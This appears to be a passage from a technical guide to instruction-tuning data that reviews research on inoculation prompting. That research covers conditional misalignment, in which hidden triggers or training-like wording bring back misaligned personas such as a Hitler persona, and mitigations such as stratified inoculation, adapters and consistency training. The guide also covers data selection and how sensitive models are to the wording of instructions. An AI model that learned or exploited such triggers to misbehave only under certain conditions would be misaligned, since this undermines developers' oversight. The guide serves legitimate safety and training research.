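A model that gives almost no misaligned answers to standard questions can still give them when the questions are worded differently. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on those requested insecure programs. They wrapped the questions in wording like that of the training prompts, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%, though GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. They call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training context.

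One of their experiments mixed 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless examples. After training on this mix without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions with the same unusual formatting as the 90 examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of the ten, the persona almost disappeared when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the training prompt, those nine gave the name Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the models without inoculation.

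Other prompts also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name, while others gave it in up to 90% of answers. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. Tan and colleagues had earlier found something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers from a model told to love owls. The training raised how often GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. In both cases, whether a prompt shared words with the behaviour or the other prompt mattered more than whether it agreed in meaning.

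The inoculation prompt's wording may affect how widely other prompts bring out the persona. When Dubiński and colleagues instead asked for the kind of answer a famous person of the 20th century might give to a personal question, the persona vanished in every run without a system prompt and returned only under prompts very close to the one used in training. That wording describes the training answers more precisely than "an unexpected character" does. But this compares only two prompts, and the researchers warn against treating it as a general pattern.

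A prompt's textual similarity to the training prompt only roughly predicts whether it will trigger the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activations just before it answers. Prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training prompt brought the behaviour back more strongly, and activation similarity predicted this effect better than text similarity did.

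A model can also learn a condition that nobody wrote. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about a road trip. The model had learned a broader condition than the examples showed, since they concerned only cooking and their instructions never linked harm to the sea in general.

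This matters for ordinary instructions as well as for dangerous behaviour. A builder who writes "If the article is about sport, use a lively tone" might assume that the model will use that tone only for sport, but when the model learns to use it depends on the other examples it sees as well as on the instruction. If every other article is about local government, the data does not show whether a report on a music festival should be lively.

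The source of the responses also affects the risk. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training responses, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same prompt. A model's own responses are more predictable to it, so it has less to learn from them.Using self-written responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

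Including written reasoning in the training responses also seemed to help, though most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the format or the answers themselves. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt was 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning and 3.1% with it. It was 6.3% when the researchers used responses from a reasoning model and removed the reasoning text.

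These results show that inoculation has limits, but it can still be useful. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, though it tested the models without putting the inoculation prompt back. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation may have worked so well there because the model was trained on its own responses, with reasoning.

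### Inoculate only the examples that need it

Real datasets are rarely faulty throughout, so a builder who adds the same inoculation prompt to every example will add it to many good ones. Wichers and colleagues tested the effect of this by inoculating clean data. The models did about as well on their main tasks as without inoculation, but inoculating clean Reddit replies lowered the model's IFEval score. A polite response to a request for a mean one breaks the instruction, and training on thousands of such pairs may well teach a model to follow instructions less closely in general. Inoculating clean code did not lower the score, perhaps because the coding runs were short (50 to 200 steps).

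In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose giving the good examples different prompts from the rest. Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of responses that show the wanted behaviour without the fault. In the main experiments, this set made up 5% of the data and was repeated until it filled 25% of the training positions. These clean examples had prompts that did not ask for the fault. Some were neutral, some were irrelevant, and some told the model to avoid it. All the other examples had the inoculation prompt.

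Across six pairings of a model with a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, this method reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts more than standard inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Standard inoculation with the same repeated examples did less well, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. The varied prompts gave the model direct evidence about where the unwanted behaviour did not belong. IFEval scores did not differ clearly between this method and ordinary training on the same data.

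Mislabelling faulty responses as clean made the fault appear much more often under ordinary prompts, while mislabelling clean responses as faulty had little effect on how often it appeared. A dataset builder should therefore label a response clean only when confident that it is.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several of these methods on three models, using a task about sports. In the table, leakage is a score from 0 to 1 for the unwanted behaviour, and retention measures how much of the wanted behaviour remains.

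| Training | Leakage: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Retention: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Standard inoculation | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.645 | 0.220 | 0.564 | 71.7% | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| Stratified | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.321 | 0.220 | 0.320 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
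| New token | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.216 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% |

Standard inoculation removed most of the wanted behaviour along with the fault, and on OLMo it did not reduce the fault at all. This is much worse than Wichers and colleagues found on their tasks. The models probably tied everything they learned to a prompt that was the same in every example. Rephrasing the prompt made both behaviours more common, at least for Qwen, which fits this explanation. Stratified inoculation did far better on all three models, and the paper's own new-token method did slightly better still.

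Some training programs compute the loss on the instruction as well as the response, which can make the side effects of inoculation worse. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), inoculation then suppresses the other traits in the responses more strongly. A builder who wants to keep those traits is better off computing the loss on the response alone.

### Inoculation without a prompt

Another approach avoids prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. They first train one adapter to show only the fault. They attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the fault, training pushes the second less towards it. They then discard the first and keep the second.

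This can work for faults that no prompt elicits, such as writing in a cipher the model hasn't yet learned. It also leaves no inoculation prompt for the fault to become conditional on. The researchers tried prompts that negated the usual inoculation prompt, copied its structure or reused its keywords. In three experiments, these prompts often brought the fault back after standard inoculation, but the simplest kind of adapter introduced no new triggers of this sort. An automated search for other triggers also found none, which the researchers call weak evidence that few exist.

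However, the simplest adapter preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompts did, on average over nine experiments. Versions that adjusted the adapter's strength preserved more but allowed more triggers, and the margins of error were wide. In the sports comparison, the adapter removed almost all the wanted behaviour.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine the fault more cleanly by using an invented token. Before instruction tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a mode, marked by the token, in which AI systems behave badly. They then trained the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same advice with the same system prompt but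 without the documents or the token. On other topics, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%. But ordinary inoculation worked better overall, and prompts similar to the training prompt still increased misalignment when the token was absent. An invented token evidently doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays confined if the text around the token can also serve as a cue.

### Closing off the training prompt

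After inoculation, the inoculation prompt and similar cues can still trigger misalignment, which consistency training can reduce. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected inoculated models' answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt restored. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misalignment under the restored prompt fell to nearly zero. It also fell below the baselines under paraphrases and less direct cues.

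The samples were small, with five answers to each of eight questions. A model that was misaligned 5% of the time would give 40 good answers in a row about one time in eight. The method also trains the model to disregard a request, which is harmless if the request is to be an evil assistant, but some readers may want a summary that ends with an opinion.

For the local-news dataset, replacing all the responses is still the best option if the builder can do it. In the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, a full set of clean examples led to less leakage than stratified inoculation. If the builder can replace only some responses, they can pair those with ordinary requests for summaries, including a few that say "Don't give an opinion". The remaining examples can say "End with your own opinion", provided that their responses do. The model then sees responses to the same kinds of article with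 and without an opinion, and only the instruction predicts whether a response will include one.

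## Choosing the mix of instructions for the whole dataset

Editing instructions one by one is worth the effort only if a model learns something from them. Some experiments suggest that it learns very little from them, and that training mainly teaches it what a response looks like. If that were all training taught, a dataset builder could ignore the instructions and just collect good responses.

### Training on stripped instructions

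Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. In their main experiment, each task had a written definition and two worked examples. For classification tasks, they cut the definition down to the list of permitted labels, leaving, for example, "yes" and "no" without the question. For other tasks, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as models given the full definitions, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800.

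Kung and Peng also trained models with misleading worked examples, which had the right format but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, these models did about as well as models trained with correct worked examples. With 200 per task, the models trained with correct ones did slightly better.

The T5 model got 12.8% of the classification answers right before instruction tuning and 43% after training on a single example per task. Picking a permitted label at random gets 42.6% right. The training also raised the share of the model's outputs that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, so nearly all of the early gain could come from learning to reply with a label at all. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52%, which is better than guessing.

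These results are weaker evidence against instructions than they seem. The stripped definitions kept the labels, which rule out almost every possible response, and Yin and colleagues found that labels were among the most useful parts of a definition. The model also had worked examples, from which it could often infer the task.

Kung and Peng's later tests on a larger model suggest that the worked examples mattered. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a definition and one worked example per task. On tasks other than classification, it scored 48.8 on ROUGE-L with full definitions and 45.8 when trained and tested without them. A LLaMA model trained only on the Alpaca dataset fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions. The first model had been trained to infer a task from an example and the second to follow instructions, which would explain why removing the definitions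 lowered the second model's score more.

### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced every instruction in the 1,030 training examples in their copy of LIMA with an empty string. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on the responses. An AlpacaEval judge compared each model's answers with those of the same model trained normally on LIMA. Scores were corrected for length, and 50% would be a tie.

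| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on responses alone came close to a tie with models that had normal instruction tuning. Pretraining seems to have taught them which responses go with which instructions. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right response for an instruction than to a response for another instruction. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after normal instruction tuning.

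The results in the lower rows of the table are more surprising. A model trained only to write poems from their titles could explain in prose how the US states got their names. Only training on chess failed, producing a model that answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues also got a 24.4% win rate from untuned Llama 2 by adding three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its answer got longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens.

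A builder therefore doesn't need thousands of carefully worded instructions to make a model generally willing to answer. But most AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary open-ended requests, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model keeps to a word limit or uses a requested format.

The training objective gives a reason to expect a difference. Suppose every instruction in the dataset of summaries (70% paragraphs, 30% bulleted lists) does name the right format. If the builder deletes the instructions, the model again minimizes loss by learning the 70/30 split, and it gets no practice in using bullets on request. It may still do so because of its pretraining, but the dataset hasn't helped. Chay-intr and colleagues' translation experiment is closer to a direct test, and there the model whose instructions kept the rules did better.

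Training on narrow data also left habits behind. The model trained on school maths often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how that dataset marks a final answer. No user had asked for that. (Hewitt and colleagues draw a practical lesson from such models: anyone who tunes a model for one task should test it as a general chatbot, because it will probably behave like one when users ask for something else.)

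### How many different instructions a model needs

A dataset of a million examples could hold 100 instructions with 10,000 examples each, or 10,000 instructions with 100 examples each. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) compared such choices in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, using a task they could control completely.

Each instruction in their task is a rule for replacing letters, such as "replace aa with bac". If the input is "caaba", the model has to find the first "aa", replace it with "bac" and copy the other letters, which gives "cbacba". A model can learn to apply one rule without learning how rules work in general, so the researchers tested it on 100,000 examples with rules that did not appear in training.

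In one experiment, researchers trained small models from scratch, varying the number of rules while keeping the total at a million examples. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, however many examples of each rule they saw. Generalisation appeared abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalised, even with only a few examples per rule.

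A second version included inputs to which the rule did not apply, and the model had to return these unchanged. With too few rules, models learned to return every input unchanged. With around 400, they learned when and how to apply a rule. Varying the share of inputs that needed no change from 10% to 50% made little difference. A request like "If the article gives a deadline, put it first" also applies only to some inputs, so a dataset with only two or three conditional requirements could plausibly teach a model to ignore conditions.

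The models needed varied rules, as well as many of them, to generalise. Models trained on rules with a restricted pattern, such as "replace aaabbb with bbbccc", where every letter comes in a run, failed on rules with looser patterns. Combining two restricted patterns, runs of letters and repeated sequences, didn't help. When a third was added, mirrored sequences, models trained on 5,000 rules were highly accurate even on rules with no pattern at all, while those trained on 500 failed completely. For someone writing instructions, 5,000 variations on "Summarise this article in N words" may be less useful than a smaller number of requests that differ in kind.

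Varied inputs helped too. With 1,000 rules, a model whose training inputs always contained the target letters exactly once got 41% of a varied test set right. A model whose inputs contained them 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times got 94%. With 500 rules, the scores were 0% and 62%. So a builder who can't think of many more instructions can still improve the model somewhat by applying the existing ones to a wider range of articles.

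The figure of 300 or 400 is not a suitable target for a real dataset, because these models were tiny and had not been trained on language, whereas a pretrained model already understands many instructions. Still, a similar pattern appeared when Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on a harder version of the task, in which it had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement. When the training data contained few different rules, the model handled only the sentences that needed no change.

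### Adding variety to code and reasoning data

In *Only-IF*, an expanded version of the same study, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested variety on ordinary training data. They started with 20,000 programming examples and replaced some with general instructions from Alpaca. With only programming data, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 64.2 over four programming scores. Replacing 2,000 examples raised the average to 67.1, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5. A second model, CodeQwen, also did better with 2,000 general examples than with 1,000 or 4,000.

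The DeepSeek model trained on 18,000 programming examples and 2,000 general ones did slightly better than one trained on 75,000 programming examples, which scored 66.4. The difference is less than a point and could easily be noise, but if quantity were what mattered, 55,000 extra examples should have raised the score noticeably.

The effect on following precise requirements was much larger. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, programming and logic problems, and replaced part of it with examples from OpenOrca or Alpaca, which cover a wider range of requests. The table shows the IFEval scores.

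| Total examples | UltraInteract only | 10,000 from OpenOrca | 20,000 from OpenOrca | 10,000 from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | not tested | 36.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 40.1 | 46.7 | 31.3 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 40.8 | 42.3 | 30.6 |

Quadrupling the reasoning data did not improve the IFEval score. Replacing an eighth of the largest dataset with OpenOrca examples raised it by 16 points without lowering the average on the other benchmarks. Leaving ordinary requests out of a specialised dataset can therefore make a model much worse at following instructions, and including a fairly small share of them can recover much of the loss.

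Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to variety, which is probably part of the explanation. But Alpaca is also varied, and mixing it in gave scores 7 to 16 points lower than mixing in the same amount of OpenOrca. Other differences between the datasets must also matter, such as the quality of their responses or how closely their requests resemble IFEval's. The letter experiments are better evidence about variety because every rule in them was equally relevant to the test.

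Guo and colleagues' comparison of Tülu 3 Persona IF with ShareGPT's general conversations suggests that relevance can matter more than breadth. For example, a broad dataset that contains no word limits is unlikely to be the best way to teach a model to follow them.

### Whether a small selection is enough

LIMA's success against the much larger Alpaca made small datasets popular in 2023, and many researchers concluded that careful selection matters more than size.

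Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, tested that conclusion by training 1,070 models from 12 pretrained models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. In the main comparison, every dataset supplied 1,000 examples, so they compared LIMA with 1,000 random examples from Alpaca and 1,000 from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. LIMA brought no substantial gain over either. In a separate test on three of the models, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000.

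LIMA was therefore right that 1,000 examples can be enough, but its careful curation may have contributed less than people assumed. The choice of dataset still mattered. FLAN, which consists of older language tasks, made models worse on most benchmarks. Datasets whose text was more predictable to the pretrained model tended to produce larger gains. This fits the poor results Ivison and colleagues got from choosing the least predictable examples.

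Harada and colleagues' benchmarks cover maths, programming, knowledge and exams, along with two chat tests that a language model judges. They don't include IFEval, so the finding that 1,000 examples are enough may hold only for general ability and chat quality.

Han and Huang found that training on a small part of a dataset can raise scores on some benchmarks but lower them on IFEval. They compared models trained on a full dataset with models trained on 10% of it, chosen by five selection methods, including IFD. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's responses, their own method raised the score on school maths from 47.5 to 55.2 and the score on a science exam from 53.0 to 59.0. But on IFEval, the model trained on the full dataset scored 48.8, and the models trained on the five selections scored between 34.1 and 42.4.

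The full dataset also scored highest on IFEval in the other three settings. With Mistral 7B on the same data, it scored 41.7 and the best selection 38.4. On WizardLM, the full dataset beat the best selection by only one to three points with both models. The WizardLM instructions are more complex, so 10% of them may already cover many kinds of requirement.

Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on how much the data covers than on the quality of each example. The letter experiments point the same way, but this comparison has two gaps. All the models went through their data three times, so those trained on full datasets had ten times as many updates as those trained on 10% subsets (about 2,400 against 240 for Alpaca). The IFEval comparison also had no random 10% subset, so we can't tell whether the selection methods chose badly or whether any small subset would have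 done as poorly. A fairer test would train on a random subset and on the full dataset for the same number of updates.

A selected subset may beat the full dataset only because it is smaller, so a random subset is an important control even on benchmarks where selection seems to help. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares random subsets of 10,000 examples with three full datasets of 52,000 to 100,000, averaging the results of five runs. The random subsets beat the full datasets by 0.7 to 2.7 points on reasoning, knowledge and programming for one of the two models tested, but lost by 1.1 to 1.6 points for the other.

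Whether a selected subset beats the full dataset can also depend on the score used to compare them. In *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), training on 100 examples chosen by a model's internal features beat training on all of Alpaca by 1.6 points on a measure that combines chat quality with standard benchmarks. On the benchmarks alone, the full dataset did better. A builder who needs a model to meet exact requirements should look for a score that measures how well the model meets them before adopting any selection method, including TSS.

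### When the starting model is already tuned

Most builders now start from a model that a company has already instruction-tuned, and more training can make such a model worse. One example is in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 36 long tasks from *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering work. In one task, the agent tries to raise the IFEval score of an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. It chooses up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000, drawn from the instruction data for Ai2's Tülu 3 models, and a fixed procedure then trains the Qwen model on them.

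An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro spent 15 rounds trying different selections of training data. It searched for instructions with particular keywords, matched IFEval's types of requirement, balanced the sources and varied the amount of data. The starting model passed 47.3% of IFEval's prompts under strict scoring, and according to the agent's notes, every selection of a useful size lowered that score. The agent matched the score only by choosing eight examples, enough for a single update that left the model almost unchanged.

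The agent took a long time to notice because it was testing on 50 prompts, where the standard error is about seven percentage points, and an early score of 52% looked like progress. It spent six rounds trying to repeat or beat that score before it switched to all 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to about two points.

In its notes, the agent blamed the fixed training settings, which it thought were too aggressive and made the model forget skills it already had. That is plausible, but it is one agent's explanation of its own failure, and the agent couldn't change the settings to check. Its selections also had problems, because it judged examples by the words in their instructions and never checked whether the responses met the requirements. The pool also had no examples for some of IFEval's instruction types, such as using a keyword a given number of times.

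This shows that a builder can't assume that relevant-looking examples will improve an already tuned model. It isn't strong evidence against the Tülu 3 data, part of which worked very well in Guo and colleagues' comparison. If several quite different selections all lower the score, the builder should try gentler training, such as a lower learning rate or fewer updates, before choosing another set of examples.

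### What to pay for first

No experiment has compared complete plans for using a budget, so the order here is a judgement based on separate results. Suppose the builder of the local-news dataset has 100 hours, and preparing and checking each example takes three minutes.

The builder should spend the first 10 hours finding out what the starting model already does. They can send it realistic requests and count how often it meets each requirement that residents care about. If the model keeps to a sentence limit 95% of the time but puts deadlines first only 40% of the time, examples of sentence limits will teach it little, and far more of the budget should go to examples that put deadlines first.

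About 50 hours is then enough to prepare 1,000 examples aimed at the requirements the model often misses, including time to check the responses. These examples take priority over general variety because relevant examples made such a large difference in Guo and colleagues' results. If the builder has to save time, 700 checked examples are better than 1,000 unchecked ones, because without checking, the builder can't know how many responses break their instructions.

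The next 25 hours, or 500 examples, should add different requests instead of more answers to the same ones. Around 350 can cover new kinds of article and new tasks, such as writing a headline, answering a resident's question or comparing two council plans. The other 150 can be ordinary requests unrelated to news, taken from a general dataset and checked in the same way. They would make up a tenth of the final 1,500 examples, the share that worked best in the programming experiment. The right share for news may be different, but a tenth takes little work to try first.

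The last 15 hours are for trial runs. The builder can train one model on a random half of the examples and another on all of them, with the same number of updates. If the model trained on the full set does clearly better on the requirements that matter, more examples are probably worth buying. If the two models do equally well, more examples of the same kind will probably add little, and any further money should go to requests that the dataset doesn't cover yet.

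Selection scores come last, and this builder can skip them because filtering 1,500 examples that someone has already read would help little. They make more sense for a downloaded pool of several hundred thousand examples, which nobody can read and which may cost too much to train on. Even then, training on a random subset of the same size is a worthwhile first step, because a scoring method that can't beat it isn't worth the computing time.

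## Testing whether the trained model can be steered

The builder of the local-news dataset now has a trained model and wants to know whether residents can control what it does. A useful test has three parts: reword a request and see whether the behaviour holds, change one requirement and see whether anything else changes, and try types of requirement that were absent from training. The builder can use the same 100 new articles for all three. The builder should also run every test on the starting model, because otherwise there is no way to tell what the training changed.

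### Rewording the request

Suppose the request is "Summarise this for residents in under 60 words". The builder writes nine other versions, such as "Can you give people who live here the gist? Stay under 60 words." For the ten wordings, the numbers of summaries within the limit are 92, 90, 91, 88, 93, 90, 89, 91, 62 and 94. The mean is 88 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of instruction sensitivity, is 9.3. Without the wording that scored 62, the standard deviation would be 1.9, so it helps to check the worst wording as well as the spread.

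Scores vary by chance even if the wording makes no difference. With a true success rate of 90% and a fresh sample of 100 articles for each wording, the scores would have a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Using the same articles for every wording usually reduces this variation.

The builder can also count the articles for which all ten wordings work. Here that number can't exceed 62, and it would be about 26 if the failures were independent. Unstated requirements belong in this test too, because Yang and colleagues found that they vary more between prompts than stated ones do.

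Small changes to a number in an instruction can matter as much as changes to the wording. Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and asked Qwen3-8B for lengths from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Raising the limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. A builder should therefore test several word limits.

### Short and detailed training instructions

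In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models on the same data with different instructions to test whether a more detailed instruction makes a model steadier. The models learned to label a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a search query from 10,000 query-passage pairs.

The short instruction was to judge whether the passage answers the query. The most detailed one was to label a passage "Relevant" only if it had "a clear, dedicated answer", and not if it only touched on the topic. Choi then tested each model with ten other wordings of the task. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of this score across the ten wordings.

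| Qwen3 model | Mean score: before | Short | Detailed | Sensitivity: before | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, whichever instruction Choi used. These models had more room to improve, since the smallest one's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 before training, depending on the wording. At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity fell with the short instruction and rose with the detailed one. Neither change was reliable on its own, but the difference between them was reliable, at 0.0103 (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). Both changes are measured from the same untrained model, so the uncertainty about that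 model's sensitivity cancels out when they are compared.

The difference had the same sign in all three training runs. A third instruction, which also spelled out what to exclude, gave nearly the same result, differing from the short one by 0.0106. Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction (0.0024), with an interval that included zero, and Mistral 7B did not show the pattern. The short instruction also gave slightly higher mean scores at all three Qwen3 sizes.

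The 8-billion-parameter result depends heavily on three of the ten test wordings. Across the other seven, the standard deviation of the published average scores is about 0.006 for the short instruction and 0.007 for the detailed one. The largest gap was on the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?", where the model trained with the detailed instruction scored 0.6900, below the 0.7019 it had scored before training. Choi's interval reflects uncertainty about the search queries but not the choice of wordings, so ten different wordings might give a different result.

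### Why the detailed instruction might have done worse

The experiment doesn't identify a cause, and the instructions differed in both length and strictness. One conjecture is that the detailed criterion didn't match the labels. The passages labeled relevant were ones annotators had judged relevant, and those labeled irrelevant were search results without such a judgment. Neither label depended on whether an answer was "dedicated", so a passage that answered the query in passing could be labeled "Relevant" even though the detailed instruction excluded it. Training on such pairs would teach the model to disregard part of its instruction, as would pairing a 50-word limit with a 200-word response.

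The smaller models showed no clear difference after training on the same labels, although the definition may have influenced them less. Relabelling the passages by the detailed criterion and retraining would test the idea.

The test wordings may also have favoured the short instruction, because at least two of them use its phrase about answering the query. This overlap could explain the large gap on the bare question, but a longer test wording with the same phrase showed almost no gap.

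In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a task with 21 wordings of the same instruction. The wording made almost no difference to performance on that task, but it strongly affected performance on a task the models had learned earlier and on tasks they had never trained on. For example, training Llama 2 with one wording of a request to summarise Amazon reviews lowered its scores on two other tasks by 65% and 55%, compared with training on the original wording. Another wording raised them by 91% and 52%.

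The better wordings tended to be those that already gave the model a low loss on the training responses. Training then has less to change, which also seems to be how inoculation prompts work. If the strict definition made Qwen3 less likely to answer "Relevant", its initial loss on the relevant passages would have been higher. This is also conjecture, but anyone with the model could check it before training.

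The lesson for the local-news dataset is to try both a short and a detailed version of a standing instruction on the same examples. Choi's results don't justify deleting requirements that the responses meet.

### How scoring can mislead

The result of Choi's second experiment, on product search, depended on how the model's choice was read. The model wrote its label in free generation, while in forced choice a program picked whichever of the two complete labels the model assigned the higher likelihood.

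| Sensitivity of Qwen3 8B | Before training | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training seemed to make the model more sensitive to wording when it was tested with free generation, but not with forced choice. Mean accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and about 99.8% of the freely generated answers were valid labels, so formatting mistakes don't explain the difference.

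The two methods can disagree even when the model follows the format. Suppose "Irrelevant" takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.45 for the first and 0.9 for the second given the first, so the whole label has a probability of about 0.41. If "Relevant" is a single token with a probability of 0.42, forced choice picks it, but a decoder that always takes the most likely next token generates the first token of "Irrelevant". The differences in the table are also small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

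A builder should use the same scoring method before and after training. If residents will read generated summaries, the main test should have the model generate summaries with the same decoder settings.

### Training with many wordings

The most direct way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to vary the wording during training. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used ten language models to write instructions for reasoning and reading tasks. Llama 3 8B was trained with 400 wordings, switching to a new one every few steps, and tested with 50 others. Its accuracy averaged 87.6% across the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between wordings. When it was trained with one human-written instruction, accuracy averaged 81.9% and the standard deviation was 4.8 points.

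About ten good wordings were usually enough for most of the benefit. But the training and test wordings came from the same language models, so real users' requests may vary in ways this test didn't cover. For the news dataset, an easy precaution is to have several people write the requests and reserve one person's wordings for the test.

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went further and changed the training objective. Its method, CoIN, makes the model's internal representations more similar when two wordings of an instruction accompany the same input and response, and less similar when the same instruction accompanies a different input and response. Compared with ordinary training of an Alpaca model, CoIN raised average accuracy by 4.4 points when the test instructions had substituted words, but by only 1.5 when they were paraphrases. Both models had trained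 on the same paraphrased data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new objective.

Varying the wording may not help if every version shares the same stock words. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on FLAN's instruction templates. They added phrases that should have made no difference, such as "without generating unrelated text", then replaced "text" with nouns common in the templates.

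The largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 53.1% on the MMLU knowledge test without an added phrase. Phrases ending in "questions" lowered its score by 35.1 points on average, while phrases ending in "answers" lowered it by only 1.2. The smallest model's MMLU score barely changed. Suzuki and colleagues suspect that the larger models had overfitted to the templates. That is plausible, but they didn't compare these models with versions trained on other instructions, and difficulty with the word "without" could be part of the cause.

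The news builder can run a similar check. If many training examples ask for headlines, the builder can add "without unrelated headlines" to a request for a summary. If the model starts writing headlines, it is reacting to the word and ignoring the rest of the request.

### Changing one requirement

Next, the builder asks for summaries of about 60 words and then about 120, without changing the rest of the request. Suppose all 100 articles contain a deadline, which the builder asks the model to put first.

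| Requirement | 60-word request | 120-word request |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the requested length | 91 | 93 |
| Deadline first | 90 | 71 |
| One paragraph | 98 | 96 |

The model adjusts its length well, but under the longer limit it often fails to keep the deadline first. Suppose the summaries of 22 articles stopped putting the deadline first and three started. If the longer limit had no effect, each of the 25 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 6,000. The builder should check whether the longer training summaries put deadlines first.

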